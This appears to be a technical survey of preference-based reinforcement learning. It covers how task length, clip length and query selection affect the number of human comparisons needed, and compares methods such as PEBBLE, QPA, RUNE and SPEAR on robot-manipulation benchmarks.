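1. Freeze the learned reward, then train new policies from scratch on it and on the true reward.
2. Give both the same exploration bonus, reward scaling and number of steps, and spend the same effort tuning the settings for each. If the oracle policy catches up, the original baseline was badly tuned.
3. If it does not, add a shaping term of Ng, Harada and Russell's kind to the true reward. If the oracle policy now catches up, the true reward was giving too little guidance.
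4. Train for much longer without the shaping term. Better guidance speeds up learning but cannot raise the best possible true return, so the lead should shrink unless the oracle policy has become stuck.

Knox and colleagues ran part of this test in 100 grid worlds. In each, they fitted an advantage function to 100,000 error-free regret comparisons, froze it, and used it as the reward for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Q-learning needed less experience with the fitted function than with the true reward, and less still with the exact advantage. They used the same settings for both rewards, but had tuned them on ten of the fitted functions. All value estimates also started at 0, which is correct for the best action under the exact advantage but usually wrong under a true reward that penalizes every step. Shaping predicts this kind of speedup, and repeating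 the runs with settings tuned on the true reward would show how much of it came from the tuning.

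## How task length affects the number of comparisons needed

In a longer task, a good trajectory can have a much higher total reward than a bad one, which makes it easier for the teacher to tell them apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the learner gets very little information from an easy comparison, because it can infer the size of the difference only from the teacher's mistakes.

### Where the logistic curve flattens

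Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the arm earns 0.1 for every step the block is in the drawer. One policy puts the block away with 100 steps left and earns 10. A faster one does so with 110 steps left and earns 11, and an arm that only waves earns 0. The teacher would prefer the waving arm to the slower policy about once in 22,000 comparisons, and to the faster one about once in 60,000. After a thousand comparisons of each policy with the waving arm, the teacher has probably never chosen the waving arm, so the two policies look equally good. In a direct comparison between the two, the teacher would prefer the faster one 73% of the time.

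The slope of the logistic curve falls quickly as the difference in reward grows:

| Difference in total reward | Chance that the teacher prefers the better trajectory | Slope | 1/slope² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 490 million |

The last column gives the factor $1/\alpha^2$ in Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of comparisons, when the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by at most the amount in the first column. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two $H$-step trajectories can differ by as much as $H$. The smallest slope, $\alpha$, is then of the order $\beta e^{-\beta H}$, where $\beta$ is the teacher's rationality constant. The number of steps affects $1/\alpha^2$ only by changing the range of total reward, so 200 steps with rewards between 0 and 0.005 give a range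 of 1.

These figures come from a worst-case upper bound, so they don't predict how many comparisons a robot will need. The bound applies the flattest slope to every comparison, although most pairs may be much closer in reward. It also allows for answers as noisy as coin tosses, although answers that nearly always agree vary very little. Estimating a single difference of 10 to within about 1 takes roughly 22,000 answers, which is 1/slope rather than 1/slope². At a difference of 1, the same precision takes about five answers.

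The teacher could instead compare single steps, which Wang and colleagues' interface also allows. The rewards of two steps can differ by at most 1, so with $\beta=1$ the slope never falls below 0.197, however long the task. Length still matters because the errors in each step's reward add up. For problems with few states and actions, lengthening the task from 50 steps to 200 multiplies Wang and colleagues' bound on comparisons by 16 and their bound on episodes by 64.

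The power of $H$ in a formula can be misleading because $\alpha$ may also depend on $H$. For example, one of their bounds on the number of comparisons of whole trajectories contains no $H$ outside $\alpha$. They redesign that algorithm to use the comparisons directly, which reduces the dependence on the complexity of the reward from cubic to linear, but the factor $1/\alpha^2$ remains.

### Comparing near-equals

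The drawer example suggests a remedy, which is to compare each policy with one that is about as good. Chen and colleagues turn this into SE-POPO, an algorithm that trains a language model to respond to prompts. The teacher compares two responses to the same prompt, one from the policy in training and one from another policy, called the sampler.

1. The sampler starts as the initial language model and stays fixed for many rounds of comparisons.
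2. During these rounds, training favours responses that have beaten others. It also adds a bonus for policies that might often beat the sampler, which encourages exploration.
3. The resulting policy becomes the new sampler, and the process starts again.

The number of repetitions is about $R_{\max}$, the range of the reward. Suppose responses are worth between 0 and 10 and the first sampler's are worth 0. A response worth 3 beats the sampler's 95% of the time and the best response beats them 99.995% of the time, so a difference of 7 in reward changes the win rate by only 5 percentage points. These comparisons cannot identify the best response, but they can identify one that is clearly better than the sampler's, since any response that wins more than 73% of the time is worth at least 1 more. After about ten such improvements, the sampler's responses may be worth 9. The best response then beats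 them 73% of the time and another response worth 9 beats them 50% of the time, so a difference of 1 in reward now changes the win rate by 23 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is worth at most 1 more than the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win probability. The number of samples needed for an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is then at most of the order

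$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out other logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate rewards. Doubling the range from 10 to 20 multiplies this bound by 128. It multiplies $1/\text{slope}^2$ by about 490 million. The seventh power is still steep, and for small ranges the exponential factor can be the smaller of the two.

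The proof assumes that the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is among the candidates. The main version also assumes that the probability of each preference is a weighted sum of known features, though an appendix relaxes this. The most important assumption for a robot is that each response is a single decision. Chen and colleagues leave longer sequences of decisions as an open problem, so their theorem does not cover an arm that makes 200 decisions while the drawer and block move in reaction to it.

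The experiments support the idea more strongly than they support the size of the gain. After three rounds of training on a model with 8 billion parameters, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on new prompts, compared with 72.4% for DPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. A separate test trained DPO on pairs in which the second response came from either the initial model or the current one. The trained model beat the initial model 89% of the time in the first case and 91% in the second. In the first case, however, the distribution of rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds, as one would expect if the trained model was already winning nearly every comparison.

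Exponential factors persist in other recent work. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also measure regret in win probabilities. They give a larger exploration bonus to responses unlike those already compared. In their theory, they divide the size of the bonus by a slope that can be as small as about $e^{-S}$, where $S$ limits the scale of the reward. Their practical algorithm avoids this exponential factor by setting the size of the bonus from past data.

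A second kind of exponential factor appears even when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the curve stays steep. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies training with a penalty for moving away from an initial policy, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The best policy can make a response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^\eta$ times as likely as it is under the initial policy. The paper proves that total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the bound includes a factor exponential in $\eta$. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the eluder dimension from the Bradley-Terry version of this bound, but keeps a factor of $\eta e^{2\eta}$. This exponential factor comes from how far the policy can move, so it resembles the coverage problem more than the flattening of the curve.

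### What comparisons add to the cost of a long task

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, make a direct comparison between learning from preferences and learning from rewards. Their algorithm starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards. To compare two actions in a state, it takes each one in a batch of $M$ episodes and finishes those episodes with the policy it has already found for later steps. The teacher then says which batch earned more on average. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the bounds on the number of episodes grow as follows:

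| | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | $H^3SA$ |
| Learning from preferences | $H^3SA^3M$ |

Both bounds contain the same power of the horizon, but the bound for comparisons has an extra factor of $A^2M$. It also depends on how reliably the best action's batch wins a comparison, whereas the bound for rewards depends on how much less reward the second-best action earns than the best one.

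Batches help with the lottery problem from the previous section. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 a tenth of the time and 0.9 otherwise, an average of 1.81, and another always gives 1. An error-free teacher who compares single episodes prefers the second action 90% of the time. But in a batch of 20 episodes, the first action gives 10 at least once 88% of the time, and a single 10 is enough for the teacher to prefer its batch. The teacher has to review 40 episodes for this one answer, which would be a lot of work for a person.

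Task length can also affect $M$. If returns range from 0 to $H$, the average over $M$ episodes is typically off by up to about $H/\sqrt M$, so $M$ must grow with $H^2$ to keep this error constant. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2026) obtains this relation for a method that changes the policy directly. The method adds a small random change to the policy's parameters, and the teacher then makes $N$ comparisons, each between a batch of $D$ trajectories from the old policy and a batch of $D$ from the new one. If the new policy wins the majority, the method moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and if it loses, in the opposite direction.

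This requires only that the teacher is more likely to prefer the batch with the higher average return, so the learner does not need to know the link function. After $T$ updates, the expected size of the policy gradient, the slope of the true return with respect to the policy's parameters, is at most of the order

$$\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\frac{H}{\sqrt D}}\right),$$

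where $d$ is now the number of policy parameters. Episodes four times as long need four times as many updates to keep the first term constant, and batches 16 times as large to keep the last one constant. The slope in the formula, $\sigma'(0)$, is the slope at a difference of zero, where the curve is steepest. As in SE-POPO, it helps to compare policies that are nearly equal.

When the gradient is near zero, small changes no longer improve the policy much, but the policy may still be far worse than the best one. The theorem therefore does not bound the gap to an oracle policy. The experiments used $N=1$ and $D=1$ on two simulated walking robots. The method performed well with these settings, probably because the simulators involve little randomness, but the experiments did not test how batch sizes should grow with task length.

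Reward networks are harder to analyse. *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) accounts for how changing the reward changes the policy, which changes the clips available for fitting the reward. Its bound on the number of samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by about 11. The paper lists several earlier bounds that grow as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, which would increase by a factor of 4, and one that grows as $\varepsilon^{-18}$, which would increase by a factor of about 262,000. The paper's proof requires weak gradient domination, which roughly means that training on the reward loss cannot get stuck far from the best fit.

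We cannot rank the difficulty of these problems by their exponents, because the exponents come from upper bounds. An upper bound shows that a particular algorithm never needs more than a certain number of samples, but that algorithm may need far fewer, and another may do better still. Proving that preferences require more samples would take a lower bound, showing that every algorithm that learns from preferences needs more samples than some algorithm that learns from rewards. Preferences carry no more information than rewards, so they cannot make the problem easier in this worst-case sense, but this does not establish how much harder they make it. Before SE-POPO, researchers had conjectured that the exponential dependence on reward range might be unavoidable, but Chen and colleagues then removed it for single decisions.

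### Preferences between moments

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why comparing whole trajectories is inefficient. It examines Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), an earlier algorithm that receives a preference only at the end of an episode and gives every step the same average credit. If the arm handles a block perfectly for 2,000 steps and fumbles it for 48, the fumbled steps get the same credit as the rest. SPPO has to compare many episodes to learn which steps were bad.

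In a proposed model called the Markov decision contest, each preference compares two moments, each consisting of a state and an action. The preference margin is a number that measures how strongly one moment is preferred to the other. One policy does at least as well as another if a random moment from its long-run behaviour has, on average, a margin of at least zero over a random moment from the other's. An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy.

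This applies the von Neumann winner to moments, so preferences can be cyclic. In one task, a walking robot is judged on height, speed and stability. Height is preferred to speed, speed to stability, and stability to height, and the best policy spends a third of its time on each.

Their algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, repeats three steps:

1. It calculates each moment's average margin over the moments that the current policy typically produces.
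2. It treats this average as a reward and estimates the long-term value of each action.
3. It makes actions with higher values more likely.

The second step lets the algorithm take delayed consequences into account even though every comparison covers only a moment. After $K$ repetitions, no other policy has an average margin over the returned policy of more than

$$4M_{\max}\,\tau\sqrt{\frac{\log A}{K}}.$$

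Here $M_{\max}$ is the largest possible margin and $\tau$ reflects how long policies take to settle into their long-run behaviour. Quadrupling the number of repetitions halves the limit. The horizon does not appear in the formula, although $\tau$ is large for tasks in which policies settle slowly. Colaço Carr and colleagues also prove that the best policy needs only the current state as input. Policies for whole-trajectory preferences may need the full history.

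$K$ counts policy updates, and the theorem assumes that the margins and long-term values are known exactly, so these results do not bound the number of questions the teacher must answer. The theorem also assumes that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single pattern of behaviour, wherever it starts. This assumption may fail if a block can fall permanently out of the arm's reach and the task does not reset.

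The simulations covered 13 tasks of up to 2,048 steps, with ten runs of each algorithm per task. A version of the proposed method learned significantly more efficiently than SPPO on 7 of the 11 standard tasks and on both tasks with circular preferences. It did worse on one task. Averaging the margins over more steps reduced SPPO's performance in most tasks. A likely cause is that averaging loses information about which steps were good. The flattening of the logistic curve cannot explain the result, because the margins here are exact numbers.

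### The length of a clip

Very short clips have a disadvantage of their own when the teacher's answers are noisy. Suppose one way of moving earns 0.01 more reward per step than another, and a clip shows only one of the two. The table gives the approximate number of comparisons needed to estimate this advantage to within 10%, if the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model:

| Steps per clip | Difference in total reward | Better clip preferred | Comparisons needed |
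|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 50.2% | 4 million |
| 100 | 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 240 | 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

Single steps are nearly indistinguishable, and comparing clips of 1,000 steps nearly always gives the same answer. The best clip length is the one at which the total rewards differ by about 2.4, so if the advantage were 0.1 per step, the best clips would be only 24 steps long. A length that works early in training, when clips differ greatly, may therefore be too short once the policy has improved and its clips are more alike.

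The table assumes the advantage is the same at every step. In a real task, one clip may contain a good grasp followed by a clumsy release, and the reward network has to learn from other clips which part was good. This favours shorter clips than the table suggests.

Shorter clips can also hide consequences. Suppose the arm can grip the block quickly but loosely, and a loose grip often fails 80 steps later. In a 25-step clip, the loose grip just looks faster. This isn't necessarily a problem if the teacher judges only the reward within each clip and other clips show the block being dropped. The learned reward will then be low for drops, and reinforcement learning can attribute that low reward to the earlier grip, as it would with the true reward. But if a person prefers the quick grip because it looks more skilful, the learned reward may favour the grip by more than it penalises the later drop.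 A longer clip would let the person see both the grip and the drop.

Some goals depend on past events that the current state does not record. If the arm may put the block away only after a green light has flashed, a short clip of the block entering the drawer looks the same whether or not the arm waited. The teacher can see the difference in a longer clip, but a reward network that takes only the current state and action as input still cannot represent it. The input would also have to include whether the light has flashed.

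## Which comparisons to ask for when labels are few

A policy trained on preferences may fall short of one trained on the true reward because the teacher answered too few questions or the program asked the wrong ones. Results at several label budgets help separate these causes. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports such results for Walker-walk, where SAC trained on the true reward earns 949. PEBBLE earned 205 with 60 comparisons and 571 with 150. The paper's own method, which asks about different clips and also changes how the program uses the answers, earned 672 with 60. On this task, changing the method improved PEBBLE's result more than adding 90 comparisons did.

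On Humanoid-stand, in which a simulated human body has to stand up, the number of labels mattered more. With 5,000 comparisons, PEBBLE earned 28 and the new method 79, compared with 503 for SAC trained on the true reward. With 10,000 comparisons, PEBBLE earned 385 and the new method 467.

### Three ways to choose a pair

The simplest rule, uniform sampling, picks pairs of clips at random. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement sampling, which favours pairs for which the reward networks make different predictions. PEBBLE's default is entropy sampling, which favours pairs for which the networks' average prediction is close to 50–50.

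Suppose three networks predict the probability that the teacher will prefer the first clip in each of these pairs:

| Pair | Predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two half-open drawers | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B: pushing the drawer sideways or hovering | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| C: opening the drawer or waving | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

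Uniform sampling gives each pair the same chance of being chosen. Entropy sampling chooses A, and disagreement sampling chooses B. The last column is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the three separate predictions. It measures how much the answer should help to decide between the networks. All three networks give each answer on A a probability of 50%, so neither answer would favour one network over another. On B, an answer would count against either the third network or the first two.

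An error-free teacher changes this a little because it never answers at random. Its answer to A would still reveal which half-open drawer has the higher true reward.

These rules often do little better than choosing pairs at random. In PEBBLE's tests, for example, the method of choosing pairs hardly mattered on Walker and Cheetah. Hu and colleagues offer an explanation.

### Questions about behaviour the policy has left behind

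PEBBLE keeps old experience, so its queries can include clips from much earlier in training. Suppose the arm has learned to reach the handle and now needs to learn to pull. The networks' predictions may differ most on old clips in which the arm flailed under the table. The teacher's answer would make the reward more accurate under the table, where the arm no longer goes. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

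In one experiment, a point moved across a plane towards a goal. The teacher answered only eight questions, about clips of five steps each. Uniform and disagreement sampling often chose clips from places the current policy rarely visited. Choosing recent clips instead led to much faster learning.

A simple bound explains why recent clips should help. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by $\epsilon$ on average over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and the algorithm's estimates of long-term value add an error of $\alpha$. Then the average error in the value of those actions is at most

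$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, as in their experiments, a reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1. Errors under the table do not enter the formula.

But the bound covers only the current policy, so the learned reward could still underrate a better policy that the arm has never tried. Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole history to test whether a wider search would help. This lowered performance on their locomotion tasks.

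Their full method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. It chooses pairs at random from the most recent episodes, usually the last ten.
2. It takes half of the experience for each policy update from those same episodes, where the learned reward should be most accurate.
3. It cuts each labelled pair of 50-step clips into 20 shorter pairs and gives each the original label.

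The third change can create wrong labels. If a clip won because the drawer opened in its last five steps, a shorter version may leave out those steps and still be labeled the winner. In the ablations, the third change helped on most tasks but not all. The first change alone improved PEBBLE considerably on three locomotion tasks.

In the main comparison, PEBBLE used disagreement sampling and a scripted teacher answered all the questions. The locomotion figures below are returns, and the manipulation figures are success rates:

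| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | SAC on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah-run | 140 | 499 | 648 | 812 |
| Quadruped-run | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 80% | 100% |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

On Cheetah-run, QPA did slightly better with 60 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 140. On the manipulation tasks, QPA led by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and the standard deviations were mostly around 40 points over five runs, so the lead could easily be chance.

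QPA also led SAC early in training on some tasks, including Quadruped-run, but its progress stalled after it stopped receiving new labels. When the teacher kept providing labels throughout training, QPA often learned faster than SAC and finished ahead on Quadruped-run. Its earlier shortfall on that task therefore came at least partly from having too few labels, even though it had chosen them well.

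The on-policy algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 largely avoid misalignment, because all their clips come from recent policies.

### Earlier attempts to get more from each label

A selection rule can choose only among clips that exist. If the arm has never touched the handle, no rule can ask about pulling it. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used the networks' disagreement to guide the agent's behaviour. Their method, RUNE, trains the policy on

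$$r_{\text{total}}=\text{average prediction}+\beta_t\times\text{standard deviation of the predictions}.$$

Suppose three networks each give hovering a reward of 0.2, but give pushing the drawer sideways 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3. Both actions average 0.2, but pushing has a standard deviation of 0.36. With $\beta_t=0.05$, RUNE raises the reward for pushing to 0.218, which makes the arm slightly more likely to try it. The teacher can then compare the resulting clips. RUNE reduces $\beta_t$ during training so that the average prediction increasingly determines what the policy learns.

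Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks, with a scripted teacher and five runs per result:

| Task | Comparisons | Success with PEBBLE | Success with RUNE added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
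| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |

Some of these gains may depend on a single run. PEBBLE's result on Door Close has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. Liang and colleagues also tuned how quickly the exploration bonus shrank and reported the best results, while plain PEBBLE has no such setting to tune. They did not report an oracle policy in this comparison, although no policy could beat the 100% success rates.

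SURF, a 2022 method, also learns from clips the teacher has never seen, using the reward network's own prediction as a label when the network's confidence is at least 99%. This adds training data without more work for the teacher, but it can reinforce confident mistakes. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, SURF outperformed PEBBLE on Walker-walk at every budget but did worse on all three manipulation tasks. On Door Open, its success rate was 50%, compared with PEBBLE's 80%.

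Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, added two terms to the loss instead. The first moves an unlabelled clip's predicted rewards closer to those of clips that won their comparisons and away from those of clips that lost, on the assumption that the teacher would have liked the unlabelled clip. The second makes the network represent states as close together if the agent can get from one to the other in few steps.

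The assumption about unlabelled clips is plainly false early in training, when most behaviour is poor, but the new method still did well on both tasks tested. With 1,000 labels on Quadruped-walk, it matched SAC trained on the true reward, at about 980, while PEBBLE earned about 400. With 10,000 labels on Sweep Into, it succeeded almost every time, compared with about 75% in SURF's published results. In ablations, each term helped on its own, and the step-distance term does not rely on the assumption. Two tasks are too few, though, to show that the method works in general.

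### How much a better choice can achieve

Theory can show how much any selection rule could help, at least in simpler problems. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, consider a program that must choose all $T$ questions before it sees any answers. Each question is a pair of language model responses to the same prompt, which a teacher compares. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the teacher's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

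Write $b$ for the difference between the features of the two options in a pair. Ignoring a small regularisation term, the uncertainty about any pair $b$ is

$$\sqrt{b^\top V^{-1}b},\qquad V=\sum_{t=1}^{T}b_tb_t^\top,$$

where $b_t$ is the $t$-th pair that the teacher compares. Optimal design chooses how often to ask each question so that the largest uncertainty over all pairs is as small as possible.

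Suppose there are two features, how far the drawer opens and how gently the arm moves, and each available pair differs in only one of them. With 99 questions about opening and one about gentleness, the uncertainty is 0.10 for opening and 1 for gentleness. With 50 questions about each, both uncertainties are 0.14, or $\sqrt{2/100}$. In general, with $d$ features and $T$ questions, optimal design can reduce the largest uncertainty to about $\sqrt{d/T}$.

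Scheid and colleagues bound the regret, meaning the largest shortfall on any prompt in the dataset, by multiplying this uncertainty by the error in the fitted weights, which adds another factor of about $\sqrt d$. The regret is therefore at most of order $d/\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that, when $d\ge16$ and $T\ge d^2$, no other way of choosing pairs can improve on this order in the worst case.

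The bound's constants are too large for it to set a practical label budget. With ten features, it takes more than 400,000 comparisons to bring the bound below 2, the largest shortfall possible in this setting. The advice to spread comparisons across features is more useful than the bound itself. It favors this over repeatedly asking about similar options, even if those are the best ones.

This advice differs from QPA's because optimal design needs one fixed set of answers for every prompt, while QPA can select new comparisons whenever the policy changes.

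*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) studies an agent that can ask a teacher to compare trajectories during training. Like Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' method, the algorithm adds random noise to the fitted reward and pairs a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy. It then calculates how much two reward functions, drawn at random from the plausible ones, would typically disagree about the difference in reward between the two trajectories. It asks the teacher to compare them only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$.

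A lower threshold means more questions and less regret. If $\varepsilon=T^{-\beta}$ over $T$ rounds, with $\beta$ between 0 and ½, total regret is at most of the order $T^{1-\beta}$ and the number of questions at most of the order $T^{2\beta}$. Leaving out all other factors, a million rounds give:

| $\beta$ | Questions | Total regret | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
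| ¼ | 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| ½ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The average regret is one divided by the square root of the number of questions. Optimal design gives the same relation, so halving the error takes four times as many labels under either guarantee. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues, which proves that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off on every problem.

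Better selection therefore cannot change this rate in the worst case, but it can change the constant, which matters a great deal with only 1,000 labels. In Wu and Sun's bound under the Bradley-Terry model, the constant can grow exponentially with the length of the task because of the flat logistic curve described in the previous section. Their main guarantee also assumes that known features describe both the rewards and how the environment changes, so it does not cover PEBBLE's networks.

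### Letting a vision-language model answer most questions

Two methods from 2026 reduce the teacher's work by using models trained on images and text. In ROVED, Ghosh and colleagues use a small model that measures how closely an image matches a description such as "open the door". The program adds up these scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as the winner. Such labels cost almost nothing but are often wrong, so the program checks them against the reward network's predictions:

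- If the network roughly agrees with a label, the program keeps it.
- If the network gives the label a probability below one in 1,000, the program reverses it.
- If the prediction falls in between, the program may send the pair to the teacher, within a fixed budget.

The teacher's answers train both the reward network and two small layers added to the vision-language model. Those layers also learn to predict which action led from one image to the next. Without this extra training, success rose and then fell, because the model's labels became less reliable as the policy changed.

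Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight Meta-World tasks, with five runs each. On most tasks, it matched PEBBLE with half as many answers from the teacher. It needed 63.5% fewer answers on Button Press, 66.6% fewer on Sweep Into and 80% fewer on Drawer Open. Reusing a model already adapted to a related task, such as a door-opening model for drawer opening, raised the reduction to between 75% and 90%.

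The method performed worse when the teacher was sent random pairs instead of uncertain ones. Even then, it could outperform PEBBLE with the same number of teacher answers, so part of the saving in teacher answers comes from the labels obtained without the teacher, and the rest comes from choosing which pairs to send.

Ghosh and colleagues measured these savings against PEBBLE and did not train a policy on the true reward. They based the label budgets on the fewest answers with which PEBBLE succeeded more than half the time, so a method could match PEBBLE at such a budget and still perform much worse than a policy trained on the true reward.

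*SPEAR* replaces the human teacher with a large vision-language model. Such a model often gives no preference between two similar images, which wastes the query. SPEAR trains a small network to predict the probability that the model will answer, and scores each pair by multiplying that probability by the information gain. Pair B in the first example has an information gain of 0.42 bits. If the model has a 20% chance of answering, the pair scores 0.08. A pair with a gain of 0.25 bits and a 90% chance of an answer scores 0.23, so SPEAR queries that pair first.

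Tests on five vision-language models support this approach. When the two images were one to five frames apart in a demonstration, the models declined to answer 76% of the time, and only 62% of their answers were correct. When the images were more than 30 frames apart, they declined 28% of the time and were almost always correct.

On Drawer Open, SPEAR reached 30% success after 960 queries, while RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that asks a vision-language model about random pairs, needed 1,640. SPEAR needed almost as many usable answers as RL-VLM-F (676 versus 729), so each one was only slightly more valuable than RL-VLM-F's. Most of the reduction in queries came from asking fewer that went unanswered.

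An ablation on the same task points the same way, though it used a simulated teacher that imitated the models' refusals and mistakes:

| How SPEAR chose pairs | Final success on Drawer Open |
|---|---|
| At random | 14% |
| By information gain | 21% |
| By the chance of an answer | 70% |
| By both | 81% |

Across six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR's average final success rate was 88.9%, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F. Besides selecting comparisons differently, SPEAR first trains the policy on a rough reward function written by a vision-language model, and later mixes in random actions to keep it exploring. Without either of these, final success in another ablation fell from 88% to 25%.

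SPEAR also learned three tasks on a real robot arm with 500 to 720 comparisons each, although a person had to reset the objects between episodes. In the simulated experiments, PEBBLE with a scripted teacher averaged 51.4%. Those experiments did not include a policy trained on the true reward.

### Distance from the oracle policy

The table below gives the shortfall in true return for locomotion and in success rate for manipulation. Where a study did not report results for a policy trained on the true reward, the shortfall is at most the difference between the reported success rate and 100%.

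| Method | Labels | Tasks | Distance from the oracle policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | 60 to 150 | Walker-walk | 29% below with 60 labels, 9% below with 150 |
| QPA | 5,000 or 10,000 | Humanoid-stand | 84% below with 5,000 labels, 7% below with 10,000 |
| QPA | 2,000 to 3,000 | Door Unlock, Drawer Open, Door Open | 16 to 27 percentage points below |
| PEBBLE with RUNE | 500 to 10,000 | Six Meta-World tasks | Not reported; at most 20 points |
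| Verma and colleagues' added loss terms | 1,000 | Quadruped-walk | About level |
| Verma and colleagues' added loss terms | 10,000 | Sweep Into | Close to zero, with almost 100% success |
| ROVED | 50% to 80% fewer teacher answers than PEBBLE, or up to 90% with transfer | Eight Meta-World tasks | Not reported |
| SPEAR | 40 queries to a vision-language model per 10,000 steps | Six Meta-World tasks | Not reported; at most 11 points on average |

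## What manipulation experiments show as tasks get longer

A small gap between two policies on each stage of a task can become a large gap on the whole task. Suppose a policy trained on the true reward completes each stage 95% of the time and one trained on preferences completes each stage 90% of the time. An experiment on a single stage would need hundreds of trials to tell them apart. If four stages must all succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently, the policies complete the whole task 81% and 66% of the time. With ten stages, the figures are 60% and 35%. PEBBLE matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks, but each of those tasks is one skill, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, so the result is weak evidence about longer tasks.

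The horizon bounds count a task's steps, which are separate from its stages. Tasks also differ in how much their stages depend on each other. In Franka Kitchen, the simulated robot has to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a light and slide open a cabinet, in that order. If it fails to open the microwave, it can still move the kettle. But when a robot folds a pair of shorts three times, a crooked first fold spoils the other two.

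Most experiments on these questions train policies offline, from recorded behaviour, so people cannot compare clips of the current policy as they do in PEBBLE. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) and *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) tested single manipulation skills. DPPO, a 2023 method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a reward, was tested on a single skill and on Kitchen. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks in simulation and on a real arm, where people also compared attempts by the policy being trained.

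| Experiments | Tasks | Labels | Policy training | Runs | Policy trained on the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Adroit | Turning a pen, hammering a nail | Human, 100 per pen dataset | IQL or AWAC | 5 | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues, Meta-World | Four single skills | Scripted, 500 | IQL or AWAC | 5 | No |
| DPPO, Adroit | Turning a pen | Human, 100 per dataset | Directly on comparisons | 5 | Yes, with IQL and CQL |
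| DPPO, Kitchen | Four stages in order | Human, 100 per dataset | Directly on comparisons | 5 | Yes, with IQL and CQL |
| Taranovic and colleagues, Meta-World | Ten single skills | Scripted, 50 or 500; human, 50, on two tasks | Weighted imitation | 10 | Only the policy that supplied the scripted labels |
| Torne and colleagues, simulation | Two objects in order; a nut on a peg | 70 or 100 pairs, source not stated | Imitation conditioned on reward | 3 | No |
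| Torne and colleagues, real arm | Cube, toast, shorts, table setting | Human, 239 to 325 pairs | Imitation conditioned on reward | 20 trials per method | No |

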